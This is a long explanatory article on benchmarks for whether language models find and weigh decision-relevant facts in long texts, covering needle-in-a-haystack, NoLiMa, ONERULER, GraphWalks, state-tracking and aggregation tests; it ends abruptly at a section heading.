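# Testing whether AI models can tell which facts in a long text matter

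## What does it mean for a fact in a long text to matter?

Current large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can take in a long novel or a company's whole file of contracts in a single request. They are very good at finding a statement in that text when the question specifies what to look for. Noticing which statements matter when nobody has pointed them out is a different ability, and it is harder to test, partly because "matter" has several meanings.

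A model reads text in tokens, which can be single characters, pieces of words or whole words. For Gemini models, 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. The context is all the text available to a model when it produces an answer, including the instructions, any documents and the earlier conversation. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can contain. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot.

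Early generative models could process only 8,000 tokens at a time, according to Google's *Long context*. As of December 2026, a million is standard at the three largest American developers. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists windows of that size for all four current Claude models. Google Cloud gives 1,048,576 tokens for every Gemini 4 model, and OpenAI's *Compare models* gives 1,050,000 for both of its latest models. The window also has to hold the answer, so the limit on input can be smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts it at 922,000 tokens for that model. The equivalent in pages depends on how much text a page holds. Google equates a million tokens with up to 1,500 pages, while Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with 500 pages, which would make a million tokens 2,500 pages. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues,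 2026) puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, so the whole novel fits in a million-token window.

### Four things to ask of a reader

The simplest way to test a reader, human or machine, on a long text is to ask for a fact that the question names or describes. The popular "needle in a haystack" tests measure this skill, called lookup, by hiding one statement in unrelated text and asking for it.

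The tester can also ask how relevant a passage is, meaning how much it helps to answer a stated question. Search engines depend on this judgment. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) examines two forms of it, whether a document answers a query and whether one document is more relevant than another. In both, someone has supplied the query.

When there is no query, whether a fact matters depends on its salience, which is how important a reader treats it as being compared with the rest of the text. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) measures salience by having models summarize the same document at several lengths and checking which questions each summary can still answer. The model treats the content it keeps in a ten-word summary as the most essential. Ten-word summaries of medical studies kept the topic and the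 condition under treatment, but they kept the study design and the statistical significance of the results less reliably. How often a kind of information occurred did not by itself predict whether the models kept it. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) applies the same method to the arguments that models give on contested topics.

Finally, a tester can ask a model to recognize that a fact changes what someone should do. A ten-word summary of a drug paper can sensibly name the disease and drop the statistics, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug may need the statistics more than anything else in the paper. To recognize this, a reader has to know what the text is about and also what the choices are and what depends on them.

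### Decision-relevant facts

A fact in a long text is decision-relevant if removing it, while leaving the rest of the text unchanged, changes which action is best.

In symbols, let $T$ be the text, $T_{-f}$ the same text without the fact $f$, and $EV(a \mid T)$ the expected value of action $a$ given what is in $T$. Write $a^*(T)$ for the action with the highest expected value. Then $f$ is decision-relevant when $a^*(T) \neq a^*(T_{-f})$, and noticing it is worth

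$$EV(a^*(T) \mid T) - EV(a^*(T_{-f}) \mid T).$$

Both terms use the full text, because the fact is true whether or not the reader noticed it. The difference can't be negative, because the first term is by definition the best available.

Suppose a company costs 100 and is worth 120 according to its accounts, so buying it would gain 20. But a clause in one of its sales contracts lets a large customer leave if the company changes hands. The customer is worth 60, and there is a 50% chance that it would leave. The expected loss is 30, which lowers the company's expected value to 90. A buyer at 100 would then lose 10 on average and should not buy, so noticing the clause saves 10 on average.

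Suppose instead that the files contain no such clause but do contain a lawsuit that will cost 5. The company is then worth 115, so the buyer still gains 15 and should go ahead. Even if the lawsuit is on the first page, fills a hundred pages of letters and turns up in every summary, it doesn't change the decision.

This verdict holds only for a buyer who can take the company at 100 or leave it, and who cares only about the average outcome. If the price were negotiable, the lawsuit would be a reason to offer less, so it would be decision-relevant. Whether a fact matters also depends on what else is in the file. Two hidden debts of 12 are each harmless alone, since either one leaves the company worth 108, but together they bring it down to 96, and a buyer who misses either of them makes a bad purchase. If the customer's right to leave appears in two documents, deleting one copy does not change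 the decision, so a tester who wants to know what the fact contributes has to delete both.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same dependence. An application needs both residency and employment to succeed. A mistake about residency can reverse an approval if the applicant has a job, but it is harmless if the applicant has no job, because the application fails either way. The paper's definition is wider than the one above, though. It counts evidence as critical if the decision could change when someone removes, reverses, weakens, strengthens or replaces that evidence. By that standard the lawsuit might well qualify, because a lawsuit costing 50 would rule out the purchase. The wider definition suits the paper's purpose of picking out evidence worth checking twice, but the narrower one is better for asking what a reader must not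 miss.

They also point out that a model can make the right decision without recognizing which changes in the evidence would alter it. They trained a model to make this judgment, and it was right 68.28% of the time, ahead of all six methods they compared it with. That is a modest score, given that the model is shown which piece of evidence to consider and only has to judge whether it is critical.

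A filter that judges relevance well can still keep facts that lead to the wrong decision. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this. In its tasks, four simulated agents hold between them twelve facts about three options. Five facts support the right option, three are true but favor a competitor, and four are irrelevant. A selection rule cuts the agents' discussion down to a short memory, and a model decides from that memory alone. One such rule, a relevance filter, kept the facts that bear on the stated criteria. When every agent held the misleading facts and only one agent held each supporting fact, even a perfect relevance filter did 23 to 31 percentage points worse than a crude rule that kept whatever the fewest agents had mentioned. The misleading facts are relevant to the criteria, so a relevance filter keeps them.

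The crude rule has few other advantages. Averaged over all the ways of dividing up the facts, it did no better than random selection, while letting the model pick the relevant facts did help (72.6% correct against 64.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model). Accuracy followed the balance of evidence left in the memory. As in the company example, what matters is the total after all the facts are included.

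A missing fact can also matter. A buyer who learns that the customer has the right to leave, but not how much the customer is worth, can't yet tell whether to buy. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced the payoffs needed for a decision with irrelevant text. With training, models learned to recognize that they didn't have enough information to act.

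Lawyers and auditors have a similar concept, called materiality. The Ninth Circuit's *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, an instruction for American juries, defines a fact about a security as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. This test is looser than requiring the fact to change the decision, since an investor could think hard about the lawsuit and still buy. For events that may never happen, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) made materiality depend on both the probability of the event and its significance, much as the sum above uses both the 50% chance and the customer's worth of 60. Auditors also consider more than size. Under *Auditing Standard No. 14*, from the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, an illegal payment too small to matter in itself can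 be material if it could well lead to a large liability or loss of revenue.

Finding such a fact does not guarantee that a model's judgment will change, so the change has to be tested by experiment. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), some models read every fact correctly and still chose the wrong action.

### How much the prompt gives away

The same clause in the same files can be easy or hard to find, depending on how much the person asking already knows. Four levels of help are worth distinguishing.

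| Level of help | Example for the company's files | Left to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Names the fact | "What does the change-of-ownership clause in the sales contract say?" | Finding the clause |
| Describes the fact | "Could we lose any customers by buying this company?" | Working out which passages fit |
| States only the task | "Should we buy this company for 100?" | Working out what could affect the purchase, and by how much |
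| Asks only for a review | "Please go through these files." | All of that, and what the files are likely to be needed for |

Someone who writes either of the first two prompts has already thought of the danger and judged that customers are worth asking about, so the model only saves them some reading. The model has to make that judgment itself only when the prompt states the task alone or just requests a review.

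In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, the blogger nrehiew divides any long-context task into two stages, deciding which parts of the input are relevant and then doing the work, and argues that a good test should make both hard. The post contrasts asking a model to repeat the second poem about tapirs with asking it to find the mistake in a financial report. The second request is clearly harder, but it still describes what to look for, because it reveals that the report contains a mistake.

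The same goes for nrehiew's own test, LongCodeEdit, in which a model has to find and repair the one broken function among many. In the standard version, the model also gets the test cases that each function should pass, and the best models of GPT-5's generation scored around 90% on shorter inputs. Without the test cases, models scored 60 to 70% even at 8,000 tokens, and most failures came from not spotting the broken function. Some of the drop may be due to a longer search, since nrehiew filled the space left by the test cases with more functions. But the drop does suggest that a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much help the model was given.

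### Recall, precision and F1

When there are several facts to find, researchers usually score a reader on recall and precision. Suppose a file contains 10 facts that matter, and a model flags 8 facts, 6 of which are among those 10. Recall is the share of the important facts that the model found, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Precision is the share of its flags that were correct, 6 out of 8, or 0.75.

Either number alone is easy to push up. If the file holds 200 facts in all, a model that flags every one of them has perfect recall and a precision of 0.05. A model that flags a single fact it is sure of has perfect precision and a recall of 0.10. F1 combines the two:

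$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score is 0.67 for the model with 6 correct flags and about 0.10 for the one that flags everything. An ordinary average would give the second model a misleadingly high 0.53. Some results use macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each category of answer.

None of these scores weights facts by how much is at stake. A reader who reports nine minor lawsuits but misses the customer's right to leave has a recall of 0.90, yet buys the company without knowing it could lose that customer.

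### Reading on someone else's behalf

Someone who reads the files can catch a model's mistake, but someone who asked the model to avoid reading them has only the model's account. They can check what the account includes far more easily than what it leaves out. In one of Imel and colleagues' tasks, a supplier passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair callouts. If the account includes the first fact but omits the second, the decision can change even though every statement in the account is true. A supervisor who relies on a model to review the long record of an AI agent's work has the same problem.

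Models also make such selections for themselves. Anthropic explains that when a conversation with Claude nears the limit of its context window, the software summarizes the earlier messages and the model continues from the summary. There is good evidence that this often works. Belcak and colleagues had models repeatedly condense their own history on a broad range of long tasks, and accuracy fell little or not at all. But those models had a stated goal to summarize for, and they could return to the source files if they had left something out. Someone who asks only for a review and reads only the result has given the model no such goal and will not go back to the files.

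## What does a needle-in-a-haystack test measure?

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the needle is the hidden statement and the haystack is the unrelated text around it. The developer Greg Kamradt popularized the method in November 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo. That model could read 128,000 tokens at once, sixteen times as many as the original GPT-4, and Kamradt tested how well it could retrieve a fact from a text that long.

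### Kamradt's test

Kamradt used essays by Paul Graham, an investor who writes mostly about startups, as the haystack. The needle was a sentence that described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The question asked for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, according to *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

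A second instance of GPT-4 then graded the answer, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, part of a library of AI tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, reproduces Kamradt's grading scale. The scale runs from 1, for an answer unrelated to the needle, to 10, for a perfect match.

Kamradt repeated this with texts of 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and with the needle at 15 depths, or distances through the text. The results slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show the scores for the 225 combinations in a grid. Kamradt tested the longer texts twice to get a larger sample.

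GPT-4 Turbo always found a needle placed at the very start of the text, whatever the text's length. Above about 73,000 tokens, it began to miss needles placed between 7% and 50% of the way through. The evidence for this pattern was weak even in 2023. Each combination of length and position was tested only once or twice, so a miss could easily be chance, and The Decoder noted that the results were not statistically significant. When the forum poster repeated the test with the same needle and essays, at 60,000 to 120,000 tokens, GPT-4 found the needle every time.

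Kamradt tested Anthropic's Claude 2.1 about two weeks after GPT-4, on 21 November according to PyPI's *Needle In A Haystack*, the download page for the code. This grid was larger, with 35 lengths up to 200,000 tokens and 35 depths, and Claude's accuracy fell steadily as the text got longer. Anthropic then reran the test and made Claude begin its answer with "This is the most relevant sentence in context:". The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs* reports that this raised accuracy from 27% to 98%. The haystack was the same, so Claude must have been able to find the needle all along but tended not to answer from a single sentence that looked out of place. According to AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, Anthropic said the problem arose with inserted sentences and not with sentences that belonged in the document.

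Grading errors can also lower a score. When Inspect Evals ran the test on two models made by Mistral, each model graded its own answers, and the larger model scored lower. One needle was the claim that the Virtual Rocket Band was the first band to perform on the Moon. The grading model sometimes marked the correct answer as wrong because no band has performed there. The larger model made this mistake more often, which might explain its lower score.

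### Where models stand now

The standard test is now too easy to separate good models. Chroma's *Context Rot*, which covers 18 models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, describes scores on it as near-perfect. Some of the cheaper models do almost as well on harder versions. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted a paragraph of facts into a long story and asked thirty questions at once. Across all lengths and depths, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 98.4% of the questions about stated facts, in texts of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 99.4% in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 78.7%, so not all small models had this ability at the end of 2025.

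Developers have moved on to harder versions, such as MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. nrehiew's example of the second poem about tapirs is a task of this type. Elets News Network's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 with Improved Long-Context* (2026) reports that, with eight needles in a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% in February 2026 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. R&D World gives 26.3% for Gemini 3 Pro at its launch in November 2025. Anthropic and Google have released newer models since. MRCR is much harder than Kamradt's test because the needles resemble each other, but the request still specifies exactly which one to return.

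### How the test helps the model

Kamradt's question specifies what to look for, so the model never has to judge whether the sentence about the sandwich matters. That sentence is unimportant in a collection of essays about startups. A model that can't tell an important statement from a trivial one could still get a perfect score.

The question also uses nearly the same words as the needle. A text search of the essays for "thing to do in San Francisco" would find the sentence. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) measures this overlap as the share of words in a question that also appear in the passage that answers it. For the standard needle test, the share is about 0.91. Overlap is common in more realistic tests too, at 0.69 for one that asks questions about a set of documents.

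Finally, the needle doesn't belong in the text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test based on whole novels, argues that this makes the needle easier to retrieve. Models sometimes notice the mismatch. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* describes a test of Claude 3 Opus in which the needle was a sentence about pizza toppings in documents about programming and startups. Claude gave the right answer and added that the sentence seemed out of place and might be a joke or a test of its attention. But Claude 2.1's results show that an odd sentence can also lower a score if the model finds it and declines to rely on it.

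### Questions that share no words with the answer

Modarressi and colleagues built their test, NoLiMa, to remove the shared wording, and the overlap between question and needle is only about 0.07. In one needle, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version of the question replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony. Other needles depend on common sense. For example, the needle is that Yuki has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat fish.

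The haystacks consisted of short snippets from ten books. The researchers first removed passages that resembled the key words of the questions or could support a wrong answer. They then combined 58 pairs of questions and needles with five haystacks and 26 positions, which gave 7,540 tests at each length.

All twelve models did well on short texts of up to 1,000 tokens, where most scored above 85%, so the questions were fairly easy. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve scored less than half of what they had on short texts. GPT-4o held up best, falling from 99.3% to 69.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 87.6% to 29.8%. Both models could accept texts at least four times that long. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, also declined. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9% to 31.1%.

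To check that the missing words were responsible, the researchers put some of them back for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. One version of the question named the opera house directly. Another kept the original question but added four names to choose from, the right one and three from elsewhere in the haystack.

| Question | Correct at 8,000 tokens | At 16,000 | At 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the opera house | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
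| Asks about Dresden | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| Asks about Dresden, with four names | 98.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Asks about Saxony | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Asks about Saxony, with four names | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

*The places stand for all the questions of each type.*

Guessing among four names would be right 25% of the time, so it can't account for the 87.2%. The result shows that the model could link the opera house to Saxony in a long text once it could locate the relevant passage. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of shared wording, because the list of names restores some of that wording but also narrows the search to four people. Still, the same model with the same haystacks scored between 26% and 98% depending on how the researchers asked the question.

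Words shared with the question can also mislead a model. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence containing the key word from the question, the longest text on which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-text score shrank from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. This is worrying for anyone who uses a model to search real files, which are full of passages that mention the right topic but don't answer the question.

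The frontier models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the drop may be quite different today. More recent results cover small open models, whose accuracy still drops sharply in longer texts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. The paper's own method uses the question to adjust how a model encodes word positions. It greatly improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, but accuracy still roughly halved between those lengths.

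A model can also name the right character by luck. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) addresses this by requiring models to cite the needle as evidence for their answer, in texts of up to a million characters. In some versions, a second needle gives the connecting fact explicitly. In others, it contradicts what the model is likely to know about the world, which would reveal whether the model is answering from general knowledge.

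### When the answer may not be there

A question about the best thing to do in San Francisco implies that the text contains an answer. Someone reviewing a company's files doesn't know whether they contain a dangerous clause.

*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) introduced ONERULER, a set of tests that adapts an earlier English set, RULER, to 26 languages. The needles, placed in a book-length text, assign "magic numbers" to words, and the model has to list the numbers for a given word. Under the instructions, the model should answer "none" if no such number exists.

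That added sentence made the simplest task much harder, even though the texts in that task always contained the needle. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy dropped by 32%. In the paper's text, this figure is an average over models, but in the chart title it is the result for OpenAI's o3-mini on English texts. If the chart title is right, the finding is much narrower, and o3-mini was unusually prone to answering "none" when the number was there. In a separate task where the right number was missing, models often made the opposite mistake and returned the number for a different word.

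Average accuracy on the needle tasks also fell from 91% to 71% when the instructions for English texts of 64,000 tokens were in Korean instead of English. A good score in one language is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will work for a company whose files and staff use several.

The models tested in ONERULER, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, are now old. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested a similar effect more recently. They used Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* as the haystack, shortened it to the length they needed, and inserted invented facts that fitted the story, which makes a needle harder to notice. Some questions were about stated facts, some required an inference, and some had no answer in the text. They tested each model twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with a warning not to make anything up and an instruction to report when the text did not mention something.

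The warning affected the models very differently. On the full-length text, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on stated facts fell from 89% to 72%, while its score for not inventing answers rose from 73% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2 points on stated facts and did not improve its score for not inventing answers. A tester who looked only at invented answers would have judged the warning a success for GPT-5 mini, but a model that refused every question would get a perfect score on that measure.

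They also compared grouping facts in one paragraph with scattering ten facts through the text in nine patterns, such as evenly or mostly near the middle. The table shows accuracy on stated facts at each model's full length, with scattered results averaged over the nine patterns.

| Model | Length in tokens | Together | Together, with warning | Scattered | Scattered, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
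| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% | 81% | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% | 72% | 72% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% | 67% | 34% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 97% | 98% | 89% |

Scattering the facts made little difference to DeepSeek's score without the warning, but it halved Claude Haiku's and lowered Gemini's by 18 points. A test with a single needle would not show this, and in real documents the facts relevant to a decision are rarely all in one paragraph.

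The paper also argues that scattering itself causes models to collapse, but the detailed results don't fit that explanation very well. GPT-5 mini got all ten facts right when they were spread evenly and none when most were near the middle, a less scattered arrangement. Each pattern was also tested with one quiz per set of instructions, and the model answered all the questions in a single response, so one bad response could make all ten answers wrong. In the quiz where GPT-5 mini got no facts right, it made no mistakes on the questions the text didn't answer, as you'd expect if it had replied to every question that the text didn't mention it. The averages are more trustworthy than the result for any single pattern, but each comes from only 90 answers.

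### What a perfect score shows

A perfect score on Kamradt's grid shows that a model can retrieve a sentence from anywhere in texts of the tested lengths when the question closely matches the sentence. Even if a model succeeds on all 225 combinations, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence, assuming the combinations are independent and typical of how people will use it. Small failure rates add up when there are many facts to find. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate of 98.4%, the chance of retrieving all of 20 facts would be about 72%, if each success were independent of the others.

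The main defense of needle tests is that a model must be able to find a fact before it can do anything harder with it. A model that can't find the clause about a change of ownership can't weigh it against the price of the company. That's true, but a low score doesn't prove that a model can't find facts. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Claude 2.1's score from 27% to 98%.

Needle tests are also cheap. Kim and colleagues point out that realistic tests of reading long texts are difficult and expensive to run, and that artificial ones are easy to control. A tester can put the needle at any depth, change one word of the question and rerun everything overnight. *One Thousand and One Pairs*, by contrast, relied on people who had read the novels to write its questions. A needle test is probably the most cost-effective way to catch a model or a piece of software that loses part of its input.

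A model's score on a needle-in-a-haystack test isn't evidence that it can recognize which facts matter. Even NoLiMa and ONERULER, which give models much less help, include a question that describes the fact to find. A model reviewing a company's contracts for a buyer could answer every question about them correctly and still recommend the purchase without mentioning that the company's largest customer may leave.

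Lookup questions are still useful as a control for tests of that harder ability. Suppose a model reads the company's files, recommends buying and leaves out the clause. The tester can give it the same files in a new conversation and ask what the clause says. A wrong answer would suggest the model couldn't retrieve the clause, while a right one would mean it could have used the clause and didn't.

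## What do multi-hop and aggregation tests add?

A model can pass a needle test by finding one sentence, but the buyer in the company example had to combine several facts. The clause about a change of ownership mattered only when combined with how much the customer was worth and how likely it was to leave, and the two hidden debts mattered only when added together. Multi-hop tests measure whether a model can link separate facts like these. Aggregation tests measure whether it can combine many or all parts of a text into one answer.

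### Following a chain

RULER, a set of thirteen tasks that researchers at NVIDIA released in 2024, includes a simple multi-hop task called variable tracking. Suppose a long stretch of filler contains four statements, far apart: X1 = 4821, X2 = X1, X3 = 9050, X4 = X2. The model has to list every variable with the value 4821. A text search for the number finds only X1. To find the others, the model has to follow the copies from X1 to X2 and from X2 to X4.

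The best models now do well on RULER. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 five questions per task at each of six lengths, and its average score stayed between 93% and 95% up to 320,000 tokens.

GraphWalks, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder. The text is a long list of one-way links between points, and each point has a meaningless code for a name. With letters instead of codes, a tiny instance might be:

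A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, D→F, G→C

In one type of question, the model has to name every point that is exactly a given number of steps from a starting point. For example, the points exactly two steps from A are D and E. In the other type, the model has to name a point's parents, which are the points that link to it. The parents of C are A and G.

Finding parents is close to lookup, since every relevant line contains the code in the question. When searching by steps, however, the model can't know that it needs the line B→D until it has found A→B, and if it misses a link, it may miss everything beyond it. The scores in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reflect this difference.

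| Task | Length in tokens | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 256,000 | 99.96% | 99.3% | 90.1% |
| Parents | 1,000,000 | 97.5% | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Search by steps | 256,000 | 91.1% | 85.9% | 73.7% |
| Search by steps | 1,000,000 | 79.4% | 68.1% | 45.4% |

*F1 scores. The Claude figures are averages over five runs.*

At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5's only mistake on parents was missing one point in one problem, in four of the five runs. All three models got worse at a million tokens, and GPT-5.5 got much worse.

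The gap between the companies is harder to interpret. Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI's announcement but changed the test for its own models. It fixed the published scoring, which gave a model zero for correctly answering that no points qualified, and reworded the question to make clear that only points at exactly the stated distance count. These changes may explain some of Claude's lead, but they don't explain why each model's scores drop as the text gets longer.

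### Facts that change

In a real file, later documents often replace earlier ones. A clause in a 2019 contract might let a customer leave, and a 2023 letter might remove that right. A model that finds the clause but misses the letter will warn the buyer about a danger that no longer exists. Working out what is true after a series of changes is called state tracking.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which tests state tracking with four kinds of change. The examples below use boxes on shelves.

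| Kind of change | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shelf A holds 4 boxes. | The one statement about shelf A |
| Replacement | Shelf A holds 4 boxes. Later, shelf A holds 2 boxes. | The last statement about shelf A |
| Adjustment | Shelf A holds 4 boxes. Later, 3 more arrive. | Every change to shelf A since its last full count |
| Exchange | Shelf A holds 4 boxes and shelf B holds 2. Later, they swap contents. | The history of other shelves too |

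The researchers derived all four versions of each problem from the same original, so the versions differ only in the kind of change, not in the number of variables or where the changes come.

The four recent models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all did well when nothing changed and when new values replaced old ones. With adjustments and exchanges, their performance fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, at most about 6% of a million-token window.

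A little mathematics helps explain the difference. Each change can be written as a function $f$ that turns the old state into the new one, so that after $n$ changes to a starting state $s_0$ the final state is

$$s_n = f_n(\dots f_2(f_1(s_0)) \dots)$$

A replacement is a constant function. "Shelf A holds 2 boxes" gives $f(s) = 2$ whatever the earlier count $s$ was, so the reader can forget everything that happened to shelf A before. An adjustment is a function like $f(s) = s + 3$, so any mistake in $s$ carries through to the end.

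The paper also measures sensitivity, the number of steps at which altering a value could affect the final result. This resembles the definition of a decision-relevant fact, except that it concerns the final state instead of the best action. Sensitivity is low for the first two kinds of change and much higher for the other two. So the models succeeded when a few statements determined the answer and failed when a large share did. The harder kind is common in practice, since sensitivity was often either very low or very high in a set of ordinary Python programs.

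Neural networks can learn to handle adjustments. The researchers trained small recurrent models, which update a stored state as they read, on up to 256 changes at a time, and the models then handled adjustments perfectly in sequences 250 times longer. Today's large models may work differently. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, language models gather the relevant information at the end instead of building up a picture of the world as they read. That approach would work for a replacement, where the last statement is enough, but would handle hundreds of adjustments poorly.

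*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) uses more varied tasks. In one, the model tracks balls under cups as the cups are swapped. In another, it tracks orders in a market and works out how many shares a new order would trade, and at what price. In a third, it is given some computer code and a long series of edits, and has to reproduce a few lines of the final version.

At 512,000 tokens, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, did nearly perfectly on recall. On the cup and market-order tasks, and a similar one with piles of coins, they often did no better than a naive strategy such as guessing. Even a model that handled each swap correctly 99.9% of the time would get through 1,000 swaps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

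These scores partly measure how well a model can keep track of the cups through each swap. The researchers told the models not to use code, and gave thinking models an extra 16,000 tokens for reasoning. One small open model wrote out the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens before it could answer. Doubling the allowance to 32,000 tokens didn't help such models much. Many agents can write short programs, though, and would probably track the cups far better that way.

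A program is less useful when the changes are in ordinary language, as in an assistant's conversations with its user. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) finds that assistants with stored memories make mistakes about the current state even when the software retrieves all the right information. The paper's system marks a fact as out of date when a newer one replaces it. On the paper's test of 234 scenarios, the system scored up to 1.8 times as high as the best alternative using the same model. Most of the gain came from marking outdated facts and prompting the model to recompute the current state.

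### Counting everything

MRCR, the test in which a model reproduces the answer to one of several nearly identical requests, already involves a little counting. The poems about tapirs are so alike that the model can identify the second one only by its position. But once it finds the right poem, it only has to copy it. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *OOLONG*, consider such tasks only distantly related to real aggregation, like finding trends in a set of documents or building a timeline of a patient's treatment.

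Their own test, Oolong, has a synthetic part and a part based on real transcripts. The synthetic part consists of short texts that are easy to classify, such as phone messages that may or may not be spam. Each one has a date and a user number, as in this miniature version:

- 3 March, user 12: You have won a free phone.
- 9 March, user 40: Running late, start without me.
- 2 April, user 12: Claim your prize today.

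The simplest questions are about totals, such as how many messages are spam. Others are about particular users, such as how many of user 12's messages are spam. The hardest involve time, such as whether spam became more common after 1 April. The text doesn't include the labels, so the model has to classify the entries itself. Each entry is around 50 tokens long, so a 128,000-token text contains about 2,400.

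If the answer is a label, a date, a user or a comparison, the model gets a point only for an exact match. Numerical answers can earn partial credit. If the right number is $y$ and the model answers $\hat{y}$, the score is

$$0.75^{|y - \hat{y}|}$$

An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, an answer off by two scores 0.56, and an answer off by ten scores 0.06.

This formula lowers scores on long texts because it penalizes the absolute error rather than the percentage error. A model that undercounts by 1% is off by one when the right answer is 100, which scores 0.75. When the right answer is 1,200, it is off by 12 and scores 0.03. Some of the decline in Oolong scores therefore comes from the formula. But the formula can't explain the low scores on questions whose answer is a date, which were generally the hardest questions.

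| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 76% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 56% | 48% |

*Scores on Oolong's synthetic part.*

No model reached 50% at 128,000 tokens. To test whether small classification mistakes were adding up over thousands of entries, Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano the correct label next to each entry. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger in longer texts. The two models had more trouble finding the relevant entries and adding them up than recognizing, for example, which ones were spam.

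Some models also failed to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro increasingly reached its output limit while still reasoning, and on those attempts it returned nothing and scored zero. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing. It tended to label every entry before picking out the relevant ones, and 60% of its attempts contained no answer. In 17% of attempts, part of its reasoning was about whether the task was feasible.

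The other part of Oolong uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons for four to five hours an episode. The model might have to count the dice rolls in an episode or name the second spell a character cast. It has to separate the dice rolls from jokes, arguments about rules and events the players later revise. Fans had recorded the answers. As the input grew from 118,000 to 175,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 51% to 48% and GPT-5's fell from 46% to 37%.

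Short texts can cause this kind of trouble too. *NeedleChain* (2025) uses texts with no irrelevant sentences, so the answer depends on every sentence. For example, a text might give Ann's salary, then state that Ben earns twice as much as Ann and that Carla earns 500 less than Ben. The model has to work out what Carla earns. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had difficulty with as few as ten such sentences. It answers without a long stage of reasoning, so newer models that work through the steps may well do better.

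### Reading in small pieces

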